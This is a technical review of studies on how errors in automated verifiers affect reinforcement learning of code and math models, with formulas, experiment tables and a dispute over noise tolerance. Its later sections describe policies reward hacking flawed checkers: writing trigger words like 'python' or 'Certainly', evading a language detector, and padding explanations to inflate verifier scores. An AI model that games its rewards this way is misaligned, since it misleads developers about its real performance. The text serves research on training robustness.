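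Many developers penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. They usually measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, they sample programs from the current policy, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each program is under that policy than under the starting model, and average the results. The divergence is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities, and 0.83 if training raises the share of correct programs from 20 to 80 percent and changes nothing else. The objective is the average advantage minus the divergence multiplied by a coefficient β.

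El Mansouri and colleagues assume that each round of training finds the policy that maximizes this objective exactly. The odds of a correct program, meaning the ratio of correct to wrong programs, are then

new odds = starting odds × exp(J/(βσ̃))

With clean rewards, the exponent is 1/(βσ). The paper shows that when J is positive, noise always makes the exponent smaller, and concludes that the success rate must settle at a lower value. That value is still higher than the starting model's success rate.

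Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, every step pushes the policy further in the same direction, so a weaker push only slows learning. With a penalty, the policy stops where the push from the reward balances the pull back toward the starting model. Noise weakens the push but not the pull, so the policy stops closer to where it started.

Rad and colleagues find the same thing when they add a KL penalty to their equation. The share of wrong programs settles between 0 and its starting value if J is positive, returns to its starting value if J is 0, and settles between its starting value and 1 if J is negative. Their claim that noise leaves the end point unchanged therefore holds only without the penalty (β = 0). Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers in the same way and point out that longer training does not necessarily close the gap when there is a penalty.

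How much the end point drops depends heavily on β, and the drop can be small when the penalty is weak. Suppose the starting model solves a task 20 percent of the time, and the verifier rejects 10 percent of correct solutions and accepts 10 percent of incorrect ones. With β = 1, a very strong penalty, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives a final success rate of 68 percent for clean rewards and 55 percent for noisy ones. With β = 0.01, the exponents exceed 150, and both rates are practically 100 percent. Rad and colleagues' version gives the penalty more influence near the end of learning, but when β is a hundredth of the learning rate, the gap is still only about one point (99.8 compared with 98.8 percent).

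The measured losses were often much larger. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several small models on mathematics problems, using Dr. GRPO and randomly flipped rewards. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after training. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | FPR 10%, FNR 20% (J = 0.7) | FPR 30%, FNR 40% (J = 0.3) |
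|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |

These results are consistent with a lower end point but do not demonstrate one, because each model trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, and slower learning would also have left the noisy runs with lower scores. Unless the penalty was strong, slower learning probably explains more of the loss than a lower end point does. J also predicts the size of the loss poorly. At J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2.

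Leaving out clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can gain from changing a program's probability, may explain part of these losses. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no effect on their equation when the steps are small enough, because the probabilities then never change enough to reach the limit. El Mansouri and colleagues left clipping out of their main runs. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short experiment raised the accuracy of the uncorrected noisy run by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that clipping stabilizes training but does not remove the bias from false positives and false negatives. They propose correcting that bias using known error rates.

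### Can more computation make up for the noise?

If noise only slows learning, a developer should be able to compensate for it with more computation. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, using GSM8K and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They varied the FPR and the FNR separately from 0 to 50 percent in steps of 10 and trained each model at every combination with 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem, for a total of 108 runs per model. All runs used GRPO with clipping, a KL coefficient of 0.01 and one pass through the data.

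More rollouts helped, but the gap between clean and noisy training remained. Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted a formula to the final accuracies. By their formula, going from 8 to 32 rollouts raises the larger model's accuracy by about 7 points, while error rates of 40 percent each lower it by about 18. For the smaller model, the same changes raise accuracy by 12 points and lower it by 30. They conclude that more computation is a poor substitute for a better verifier.

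The fit has weaknesses. It adds the effects of rollouts and noise separately, which makes extra rollouts help equally at every noise level, so it can't be used to test whether they narrow the gap. For the larger model, the fitted score is also about 7 points higher for training with 10 percent of each error than for error-free training. Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each combination only once and advise caution about the fitted optimum, an FPR of about 30 percent.

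A further set of runs used equal FPR and FNR, with between 4 and 64 rollouts. Here extra computation did make up for some noise. The larger model did better with 64 rollouts and error rates of 30 percent than with 4 rollouts and no errors, and the smaller model did so at 40 percent. But this took 16 times as many rollouts, and training without errors also improves with more rollouts until the model reaches its limit.

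The study is a weaker test of "rate, not fate" than it first appears. Rad and colleagues expect more rollouts or more steps to speed up learning, but their equation for the average update does not include the number of rollouts. A larger group mainly reduces random variation around that average, by a factor of about the square root of the group's size. Reaching the same end point would take more steps. One pass through GSM8K's 7,473 training problems is only about 230 steps if each batch holds 32 problems, compared with 1,410 in the Python experiment.

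Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass because the training reward had leveled off well before the end at every noise level. That counts against the idea that noise only delays learning, although a slow 1/t decline in errors can also look like a plateau. The KL penalty could have caused a real plateau, but by the formulas above it should have little effect at a coefficient of 0.01. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train without a penalty until the noisy runs had clearly stopped improving. Rad and colleagues left out the penalty but stopped too early, and the other two teams included it.

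The distinction may matter little to a developer with a fixed budget. If noise doubles or triples the training time needed, the model will be less accurate when the budget runs out, even if unlimited training would have closed the gap.

### What the equation assumes

The equation describes the average of many small updates, but in practice groups often contain only 8 or 16 rollouts, and steps can be large enough for clipping to matter. When J is close to 0, the average update is so small that random variation may outweigh it over a run of ordinary length.

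The equation also treats each task separately, with its own probabilities. In a language model, training on one task changes the answers to others. This can spread a useful method, but it can also spread damage much faster than the equation predicts, as the collapse at J = −0.1 suggests. Models also differ in ways that J does not capture. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment that flipped the rewards for a random share of the questions. With 40 percent flipped (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, close to the 75.9 percent it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

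For code, the derivation's most important assumption is that errors do not depend on the program's content, so every wrong program has the same chance of passing. This does not hold for the persistent errors of a stored test suite. Even if J starts out high, training does not remove a bug that the tests always miss.

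## How much random error code models have tolerated in experiments

In theory, a verifier with random errors still improves the policy as long as J is positive. But developers have a limited number of training steps, so they need to know how much a given error rate lowers accuracy. Plesner and colleagues measured this for code by flipping a chosen share of test results during training and then scoring the trained models with the original tests.

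The training set was the standard MBPP split of 374 problems, and another 90 were used for evaluation. The main models were Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Zhipu's GLM4 9B. The reward was the fraction of a problem's three tests that a program passed, or −0.25 if the answer contained no code block. Training used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Each step covered 48 problems, so over 260 steps each problem came up about 33 times, with newly drawn flips each time. One run took about 64 hours of computation on an H100 chip, which limited the number of repeat runs per setting.

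### Four ways to flip the same tests

In this example, a group of four programs is run on three tests. Programs A and B are correct and pass every test (PPP), while C and D are wrong and fail every test (FFF). The table shows the results and each program's advantage after one flip of each kind.

| Flip | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPP, +1.00 | PPP, +1.00 | FFF, −1.00 | FFF, −1.00 |
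| One cell (A on test 1) | FPP, +0.58 | PPP, +1.35 | FFF, −0.96 | FFF, −0.96 |
| One row (A on every test) | FFF, −0.58 | PPP, +1.73 | FFF, −0.58 | FFF, −0.58 |
| One column (test 1 for every program) | FPP, +1.00 | FPP, +1.00 | PFF, −1.00 | PFF, −1.00 |
| Whole grid | FFF, −1.00 | FFF, −1.00 | PPP, +1.00 | PPP, +1.00 |

The cell flip reduces A's advantage, and the row flip makes A look like a wrong program. The column flip lowers the correct programs' scores to 2/3 and raises the wrong programs' scores to 1/3, but the advantages stay the same because GRPO divides the smaller gap by a smaller standard deviation. This is true only because every program passes all the tests or none. If C had failed only test 1, the flip would give it a perfect score and put it above both correct programs.

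The kinds of flip also differ in how many groups they affect. With 16 programs per group, three tests and a flip rate of 10 percent, cell flips leave only 0.6 percent of groups unaffected, row flips 19 percent, column flips 73 percent and whole-group flips 90 percent.

### Why flipping a whole group does little damage

A whole-group flip changes every reward r to 1 − r. The group's average changes from μ to 1 − μ, and its standard deviation σ stays the same. The new advantage of program i is therefore

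A′ᵢ = [(1 − rᵢ) − (1 − μ)] / σ = −(rᵢ − μ) / σ = −Aᵢ

The flip happens with probability p, so the average advantage is

E[A′ᵢ] = (1 − p)Aᵢ + p(−Aᵢ) = (1 − 2p)Aᵢ

As long as the noise rate p is below 50 percent, the average update points in the same direction as it would with clean rewards, but it shrinks to 0.4 times its clean size at 30 percent noise and 0.2 times at 40 percent. In a batch of 48 problems, about 5 push the policy in the wrong direction at 10 percent noise, 14 at 30 percent and 19 at 40 percent.

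Repeated encounters with the same problem also help. If a majority vote were taken over the model's 33 encounters with a problem, the flipped rewards would win less than 1 percent of the time at a flip rate of 30 percent, but 12 percent of the time at 40 percent. This is only a rough picture because the policy changes between encounters, but it suggests why models might stop tolerating the errors somewhere between those two rates.

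Row flips and whole-group flips have the same error rate and average reward, but only row flips can create false differences in reward between equally correct programs. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are correct. Their clean rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero, and flipping the whole group keeps them equal. If a row flip hits one program, that program gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26, so the update penalizes a correct program. At an error rate of 10 percent, row flips create false differences in about four out of five all-correct groups. Such groups are probably common on MBPP, where trained models solve most problems on nearly every attempt.

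Plesner and colleagues note two limits to the derivation. Their training code never flips the penalty for a missing code block, so a whole-group flip does not exactly reverse the advantages when some answers in the group lack code. Clipping also affects positive and negative advantages differently once the policy differs from the one that wrote the programs, so a reversed advantage does not always produce a reversed update.

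### The measured losses

For whole-group flips on Qwen3 8B, Plesner and colleagues compared 37 runs at the same two late checkpoints. The score is the average reward on the 90 validation problems, and the untrained model scored 0.487.

| Flip rate | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
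| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

At error rates up to 20 percent, the average score stays within 1 point of clean training. It is 2 points lower at 30 percent and clearly lower at 40 percent. The intervals are much wider than 1 point, so a real loss of nearly 3 points at 20 percent would also fit the data. They also cover only the variation between training runs, not the choice of the 90 validation problems. Each problem is worth 1.1 points, so a different set could give different gaps. At 50 percent, the four runs ended so far apart that the usual formula gives an impossible value for the lower end of the interval.

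The model trained with 40 percent random error could still find solutions but produced them less reliably. With two runs per setting, the best score for solving a problem on the first attempt, with all three tests passed, fell from 81.4 to 75.6 percent. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 89.4 percent in both cases.

These losses are small compared with those Rad and colleagues measured on harder Python problems, where an FPR of 20 percent and an FNR of 10 percent reduced the gain from training by about a quarter. Whole-group flips at 20 percent reduced Qwen3 8B's gain by less than 2 percent. The experiments differ in at least two important ways. Rad and colleagues flipped each program's verdict independently, and they stopped after two passes through the data, while accuracy was still rising. If noise mainly slows learning, a run with 33 passes over easy problems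 has much more time to catch up.

The comparison of the four flips at 10 percent points to structure as part of the explanation.

| Flips at 10% | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, final | Runs | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, final | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.884 | 4 | 0.905 | 0.884 | 3 |
| Whole group | 0.891 | 0.883 | 6 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 3 |
| Column | 0.893 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.891 | 0.869 | 1 |
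| Row | 0.864 | 0.863 | 2 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 1 |
| Cell | 0.854 | 0.852 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.864 | 1 |

Row and cell flips lowered scores by 2 to 5 points, depending on the model and checkpoint. Whole-group flips lowered them by 1 point or less, and column flips lowered them less than row or cell flips in every comparison. The direction of these differences is the same in both models, so it is fairly credible, but the sizes of the effects come from one or two runs.

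Final scores alone can make noise look helpful, as they do for a third model, Llama 3.1 8B. With clean rewards, it peaked at 0.658 and fell to 0.505 by the end of training. With whole-group flips at 10 percent, it peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542.

### Judges that predict the test results

Plesner and colleagues also replaced test execution with a language model judge, which read the program and each test and predicted whether the program would pass. Unlike the injected flips, the judge's errors depend on what the program contains. Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 for real tests. Each result comes from one run.

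Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct programs, but the smaller one also accepted many incorrect programs. An earlier version of the paper concluded that developers should raise a verifier's precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) even if that lowers its recall (the share of correct programs it accepts). The current version drops that advice and states that the results do not establish that false positives are inherently more harmful than false negatives.

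One reason is that the researchers measured each judge on programs from the policy it had trained. A judge with an FPR of 20 percent and an FNR of 5 percent has a precision of 95 percent if four fifths of the programs are correct, but 83 percent if only half are. A weak policy can therefore cause low precision as well as result from it. The two judges also differ in more than precision, and surviving records do not show which of two scoring rules each judge's run used.

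A separate experiment was meant to vary FPR and FNR independently. It used the version of whole-group flips that decides separately whether to flip a group's passes and whether to flip its failures. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the chances that a group's advantages survive, vanish or reverse, so the design can't show which kind of error is worse.

The 25 runs in that experiment still help estimate how much scores vary by chance. They include ten pairs with the FPR and FNR swapped. The design gives both runs in a pair practically the same noise, but their best scores differ by up to 2.6 points. With an FPR of 50 percent and an FNR of 5 percent, the best score was 0.878, and with the rates swapped it was 0.896. With rates of 50 and 15 percent, the run with more false positives did better, at 0.886 compared with 0.860. Any gap of 2 or 3 points between single runs on MBPP could likewise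 be due to chance.

The earlier version also suggested that mild noise might help training by keeping the policy from settling on a poor solution. Its evidence was a toy problem in which noise helped an optimizer escape dips in a mathematical surface. The current version says that the toy problem does not test what happens in a language model, and that the (1 − 2p) result explains the tolerance without assuming that noise helps.

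### The dispute in mathematics

Research on mathematics problems has produced much stronger claims both for and against noise tolerance. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B scored within 4 points of clean training on MATH-500 with 40 percent of rewards flipped, and its training collapsed only when the flip rate reached 50 percent. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found no safe level of noise. The loss in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 percent with 10 percent noise to 9.8 percent with 100 percent noise.

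The two teams mean different things by noise. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards by question, giving all of the model's answers to a flipped question the opposite reward, as in a whole-group flip. A correct answer still gets the reward 60 percent of the time and a wrong one 40 percent of the time, so on average the reward favors correct answers on every question.

Zhu and Kang instead replaced answers in the answer key. For each affected question, they stored one wrong answer and rewarded the model only for matching it. A correct answer to that question always failed, and the same wrong answer earned the reward in each of the three passes through the data. The wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained, so the key often rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. When trained only on wrong answers, the model earned an average reward 149 percent higher than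 it did with correct ones. At a noise level of 10 percent, the other 90 percent of questions keep their correct answers.

Zhu and Kang object that random flips are unrealistic because verifiers are usually deterministic in practice. Their criticism applies equally to the MBPP experiments, since a wrong expected output in a stored test suite, like the wrong answer key they describe, stays wrong every time it is used.

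A smaller disagreement concerns whether errors do more harm when they affect single answers or all the answers to a question. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected flips of single answers only to slow convergence, with little effect on the final result. On MBPP, however, flipping single programs did more harm than flipping whole groups. The training algorithms may explain the difference. Lv's team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward, and an answer's advantage is roughly its actual reward minus the prediction. With either kind of flip, a flip rate of p then shrinks an answer's advantage, on average, to 1 − 2p times its clean value. Whole-question flips are noisier because they push all of a question's answers the wrong way together. GRPO compares programs within a group, so a single flipped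 program also distorts the others' advantages.

The part of Zhu and Kang's study most relevant to code is about translating questions into SQL, the database query language. They used BIRD, a dataset that normally counts a query as correct if running it returns the same result as a reference query written by a person. They drew 600 training examples at random, checked them by hand and corrected 372 (62 percent). Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12 percent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. These are real human errors in the dataset itself, and the task involves running code. The study compares only two versions of the dataset, so it does not give a tolerance threshold, but it shows that such errors can lower accuracy by several points even when training still works.

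### Improvement without an informative reward

A model can improve under noisy rewards without learning from them. The clearest evidence comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The paper attributes this gain to clipping, which can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards contain no information. One such habit in this model is writing code as part of its reasoning without running it. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent under uninformative rewards.

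The formulas that Plesner and colleagues derive for clipping show how this could happen. Suppose clipping stops rewarding changes once a token's probability leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2 times its starting value. If the advantage is equally likely to be positive or negative, the average update is zero inside that range and moves the probability back toward the range outside it. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 percent, because probabilities can't exceed 1. It can leave the range only by falling, and clipping then tends to raise it again. A rare token can leave in either direction. Overall, clipping therefore tends to preserve the model's most common choices.

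*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains to memorized test problems that had leaked into the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that this type of training activates memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its choices. Any of these effects could make a noisy verifier look more useful than it is, and their strength varies by model.

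Shao and colleagues also reported that wrong answer keys work nearly as well as correct ones. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in that dataset and found that 8 were right. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4 percent of the dataset. Training on the remaining wrong answers gave 9.0 percent lower accuracy on MATH-500 than clean training, about the same result as rewarding the model only for putting its final answer in a box. When they used random integers as the answer key, training made the model worse.

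A low starting score can also exaggerate a gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models and found discrepancies. If the original evaluation understates what a model can do, the gain may come only from training it to answer in the expected form.

A better baseline is a run whose reward never checks correctness. Lv and colleagues included one that rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored the final answer. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 70.2 percent before declining. With accurate rewards, it peaked at 75.9 percent, so checking the answers added only 5.6 points. With 40 percent of the rewards flipped, the peak was 3.8 points lower than with accurate rewards. That loss is two thirds of what accurate checking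 added, but only about 5 percent of the total gain from the starting score.

On MBPP, the closest setting to a baseline with uninformative rewards is 50 percent whole-group flips. The test results then don't indicate which programs are correct, but a missing code block is still penalized. Four runs rose from 0.487 to an average best score of 0.599 and then mostly deteriorated, while clean training reached 0.900. Most of the gain on MBPP therefore seems to require informative test results, and the tolerance at 20 or 30 percent seems to be more than a side effect of training.

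The control is imperfect because reversing half of the groups also adds variation that can damage the policy. A higher score also doesn't always mean better programming. Early in training, the models often reached their word limit before writing an answer, and their responses became shorter as training went on. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate improvements in completing answers from improvements in solving problems. A training run that rewarded any complete code block, without testing the code, would help separate the two.

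## Errors that repeat: delay, plateau and collapse

When a verifier flips rewards at random, the policy can't make a mistaken pass more likely by changing how it writes an answer. But many real errors depend on what the policy writes. If the verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to write that word. If it rejects correct answers in a certain format, the policy can learn to avoid that format. The word or format that causes the error is its trigger.

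Error rates can change greatly as the policy learns to use or avoid triggers. If a checker is exact except that it accepts every answer containing a certain word, its FPR is the share of wrong answers that contain the word. If that share is 5 percent when training starts, J is 0.95, close to perfect. Once every answer contains the word, the FPR is 100 percent and J is 0. If a certain format instead triggers false negatives, the FNR falls and J rises as the policy stops using that format. J at the start is therefore a poor guide to how training will end.

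### An arithmetic task with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues (2026) studied such errors on sums like 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. A program can check these answers exactly, so the reward contained only the errors the team planted. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 questions per step and four answers per question. No question was repeated, so the policy could only learn habits that worked across questions, not which wrong answer passed on a particular one.

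The table shows pass@1 on 500 new questions after training. The untrained models scored 20.6 and 16.2. In a delay, the policy improves more slowly but approaches the result of clean training. In a plateau, it stops improving well below that level, and in a collapse, it loses nearly all its ability to do the task.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | – |
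| Random, FPR 20% | 84.0 | 89.7 | Delay |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Random, FNR 20% | 85.3 | 89.2 | Delay |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9 | 50.8 | Plateau |
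| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

The same kinds of outcome appeared with three random seeds, with Dr. GRPO and another algorithm, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But "delay" understates the effect in some runs. With a random FNR of 50 percent, OLMo was still 13.5 points below clean training when the run ended, which Gupta and Joshi classify as a lower end point.

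The format errors did little lasting harm because the policy could avoid them. When the checker rejected correct answers containing the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula, the policy stopped using the marker and then learned from accurate rewards.

For this reason, even a very high FNR can be temporary. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. The FNR began close to 100 percent, so J was near 0. Random errors at that level would leave almost nothing to learn from. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, though after a longer delay than with the format errors.

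This escape is possible only if some correct answers pass. If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, the policy gets no useful signal there. The same is true of a task whose faulty test rejects every program.

### How accepting near misses stops learning

For a true answer of 1,043.92, the 10 percent tolerance accepts anything from about 940 to 1,148. The policy soon learned to give answers in that range, and by about step 50 the FPR was close to 100 percent, so almost every answer earned the reward. If 98 percent of answers pass, 92 percent of groups of four contain only passing answers, and every advantage in those groups is zero. Training stalls before the policy has learned to get the last digits right.

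Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, counted how often this happens on a different task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. One of their verifiers checked only whether the explanation named the right decision and ignored the reasons it gave. Nearly every answer passed almost from the start of training, and 137 of the 150 training steps produced no learning signal. The quality of the reasons, scored from 0 to 1, fell slightly, from 0.731 to 0.714. With an exact verifier, it reached an average of 0.871.

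Rewarding every answer that contained "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The policy learned to open its answers with the word and then worked through most sums correctly, but the reward no longer separated right sums from wrong ones.

A plateau may leave much of the model's ability intact. After training with the "Certainly" error, Qwen solved 90.0 percent of questions at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0 percent after clean training. The error had mainly kept it from learning to solve them reliably. By contrast, after training with the "python" error, it solved only 4.0 percent in 16 attempts, down from 86.2 percent before training.

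### How a rewarded word causes collapse

The two words had different effects because the model tends to write different things along with them. When the checker rewarded "python", the policy wrote Python-like code and an invented output, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. Asked for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, it reported −33.054 instead of 79.637. It had replaced the step-by-step arithmetic that produced correct answers with code it could not run.

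Language model judges can have such flaws without anyone planting them. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to accept stock openings, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

In the "python" runs, the checker accepted every correct answer, so J was 1 − FPR, which cannot be negative. Rad and colleagues' equation therefore predicts improvement or, at worst, no change. The prediction fails because the equation gives every wrong answer the same chance of passing. The example below shows what can happen when wrong answers containing "python" always pass and all other wrong answers always fail. It uses the same rule, that a type's fitness is its share times its advantage.

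| Kind of answer | Share | Advantage | Fitness | Fitness minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | +0.5 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Wrong, with the word | 60% | +0.5 | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| Wrong, without the word | 20% | −2.0 | −0.40 | −0.52 |

Three quarters of the wrong answers pass, so J is 0.25. The share of correct answers still falls, because the wrong answers that pass are more common and grow faster. They mostly displace rejected answers, but they also displace some correct ones.

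This calculation treats one question in isolation. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a policy whose parameters affect all its answers. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate. Let p be the share of answers that pass and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. The ratio of accepted wrong answers (H) to correct answers (G) then changes according to

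d ln(H/G)/dt = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

Each s is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log probability of one kind of answer, and N stands for rejected answers. The term with q is never negative and grows as accepted errors account for more of the reward. The other term is positive when the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones favors accepted errors even more. It is negative when learning the task properly makes the errors less likely, and it can then outweigh the term with q.

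In a simple simulated choice problem, the result depended on the starting value of q. When 10 percent of accepted answers were wrong at the start, both the reward and correctness rose. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell. At 50 percent, correctness fell throughout while the reward kept rising.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues propose a measure of whether a trigger tends to accompany correct or wrong answers. They take a sample of the policy's answers and compute the advantage A* that each would get from an exact verifier. The conditional advantage of a trigger t is the average of these values over the set Sₜ of answers that contain it:

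C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) × Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the answers yᵢ in Sₜ

Suppose four of eight answers to a question are correct, so the exact advantages are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. One phrase appears in three correct answers and one wrong answer, which gives it a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = +0.5. Another phrase appears only in a single wrong answer, so its conditional advantage is −1. A checker that accepts all correct answers and any wrong answer containing the first phrase has an FPR of 25 percent and a J of 0.75. A checker that does the same for the second phrase has the same FPR and J, but it rewards a phrase associated with wrong answers.

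To test whether the measure predicts outcomes, the team collected 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model and picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of them. They trained one model per phrase, using all 30 suitable phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. The checker accepted any answer containing that model's phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

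| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare. "Add the first" describes a step in doing the sum, so it spread along with correct working until nearly every answer passed. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common. For example, "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt endlessly instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common. Correct answers mostly lacked this phrase, so it became rarer as they became more frequent, and the checker's flaw stopped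 mattering.

The four runs don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the drop in accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The products for "reason step by" and "let me verify" are both negative and close to zero, but their final rewards are 0.02 and 0.89. The two phrases with positive products have final rewards between these. It works better to use initial frequency to judge whether a habit is common enough to take hold, and conditional advantage to judge how it affects the answers if it does.

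Measuring error rates at the start would not have revealed these differences. About 80 percent of the untrained model's answers were wrong, so a phrase found in 12.8 percent of all answers could appear in at most 16 percent of the wrong ones. J therefore started at 0.84 or higher in all four runs. The run with a random FPR of 50 percent started with a lower J, 0.5, and ended with a pass@1 of 87.4.

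### What the starting error rate misses

Making a checker stricter can make it do more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only above the true value or only below it. This lowered the initial FPR, but the FPR again rose to nearly 100 percent, and the trained models, especially OLMo, did worse than with the full range. Aiming at the true value is still a good way to earn the reward when the checker accepts near misses on both sides, but accepting them on only one side pulls the policy toward overestimating or underestimating.

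The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" error had no effect on it. But it could answer many questions correctly without "Certainly", and it plateaued much lower than the base model when that word was rewarded. When near misses were rewarded, it collapsed at most tolerances, probably because it could already get close to the right answer, so the reward could do little to improve it.

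Some triggers are hard to hit reliably. When the checker accepted any answer whose length fell in a given interval, the FPR usually stayed below 30 percent and the errors only delayed training. Wider intervals, and intervals near the 300 tokens that a well-trained model normally used, were easier to exploit and led to something closer to a plateau.

A trigger can also fail because it works too rarely. When the word "python" earned a mistaken pass 80 percent of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover around step 100. At 50 percent, neither model exploited the word, and training was almost as good as with a clean verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but their formula for it uses only exact rewards, so its value doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that wrong answers with the word passed only half the time,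 while correct answers always passed.

Errors can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" error with the one that rejects English, giving the rejection priority. Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely. The team conclude from such results that summary measures such as J cannot reliably predict how a flawed verifier will affect training.

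Arunkumar and colleagues are more optimistic about prediction. Before training, they tested each of their flawed verifiers on pairs of explanations of known quality. They measured how often it scored the worse explanation higher and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. One verifier rewarded explanations for naming enough features of the request to determine the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. It scored the worse explanation higher 21 percent of the time, and its scores were too high on average. During training, the policy added irrelevant features to its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

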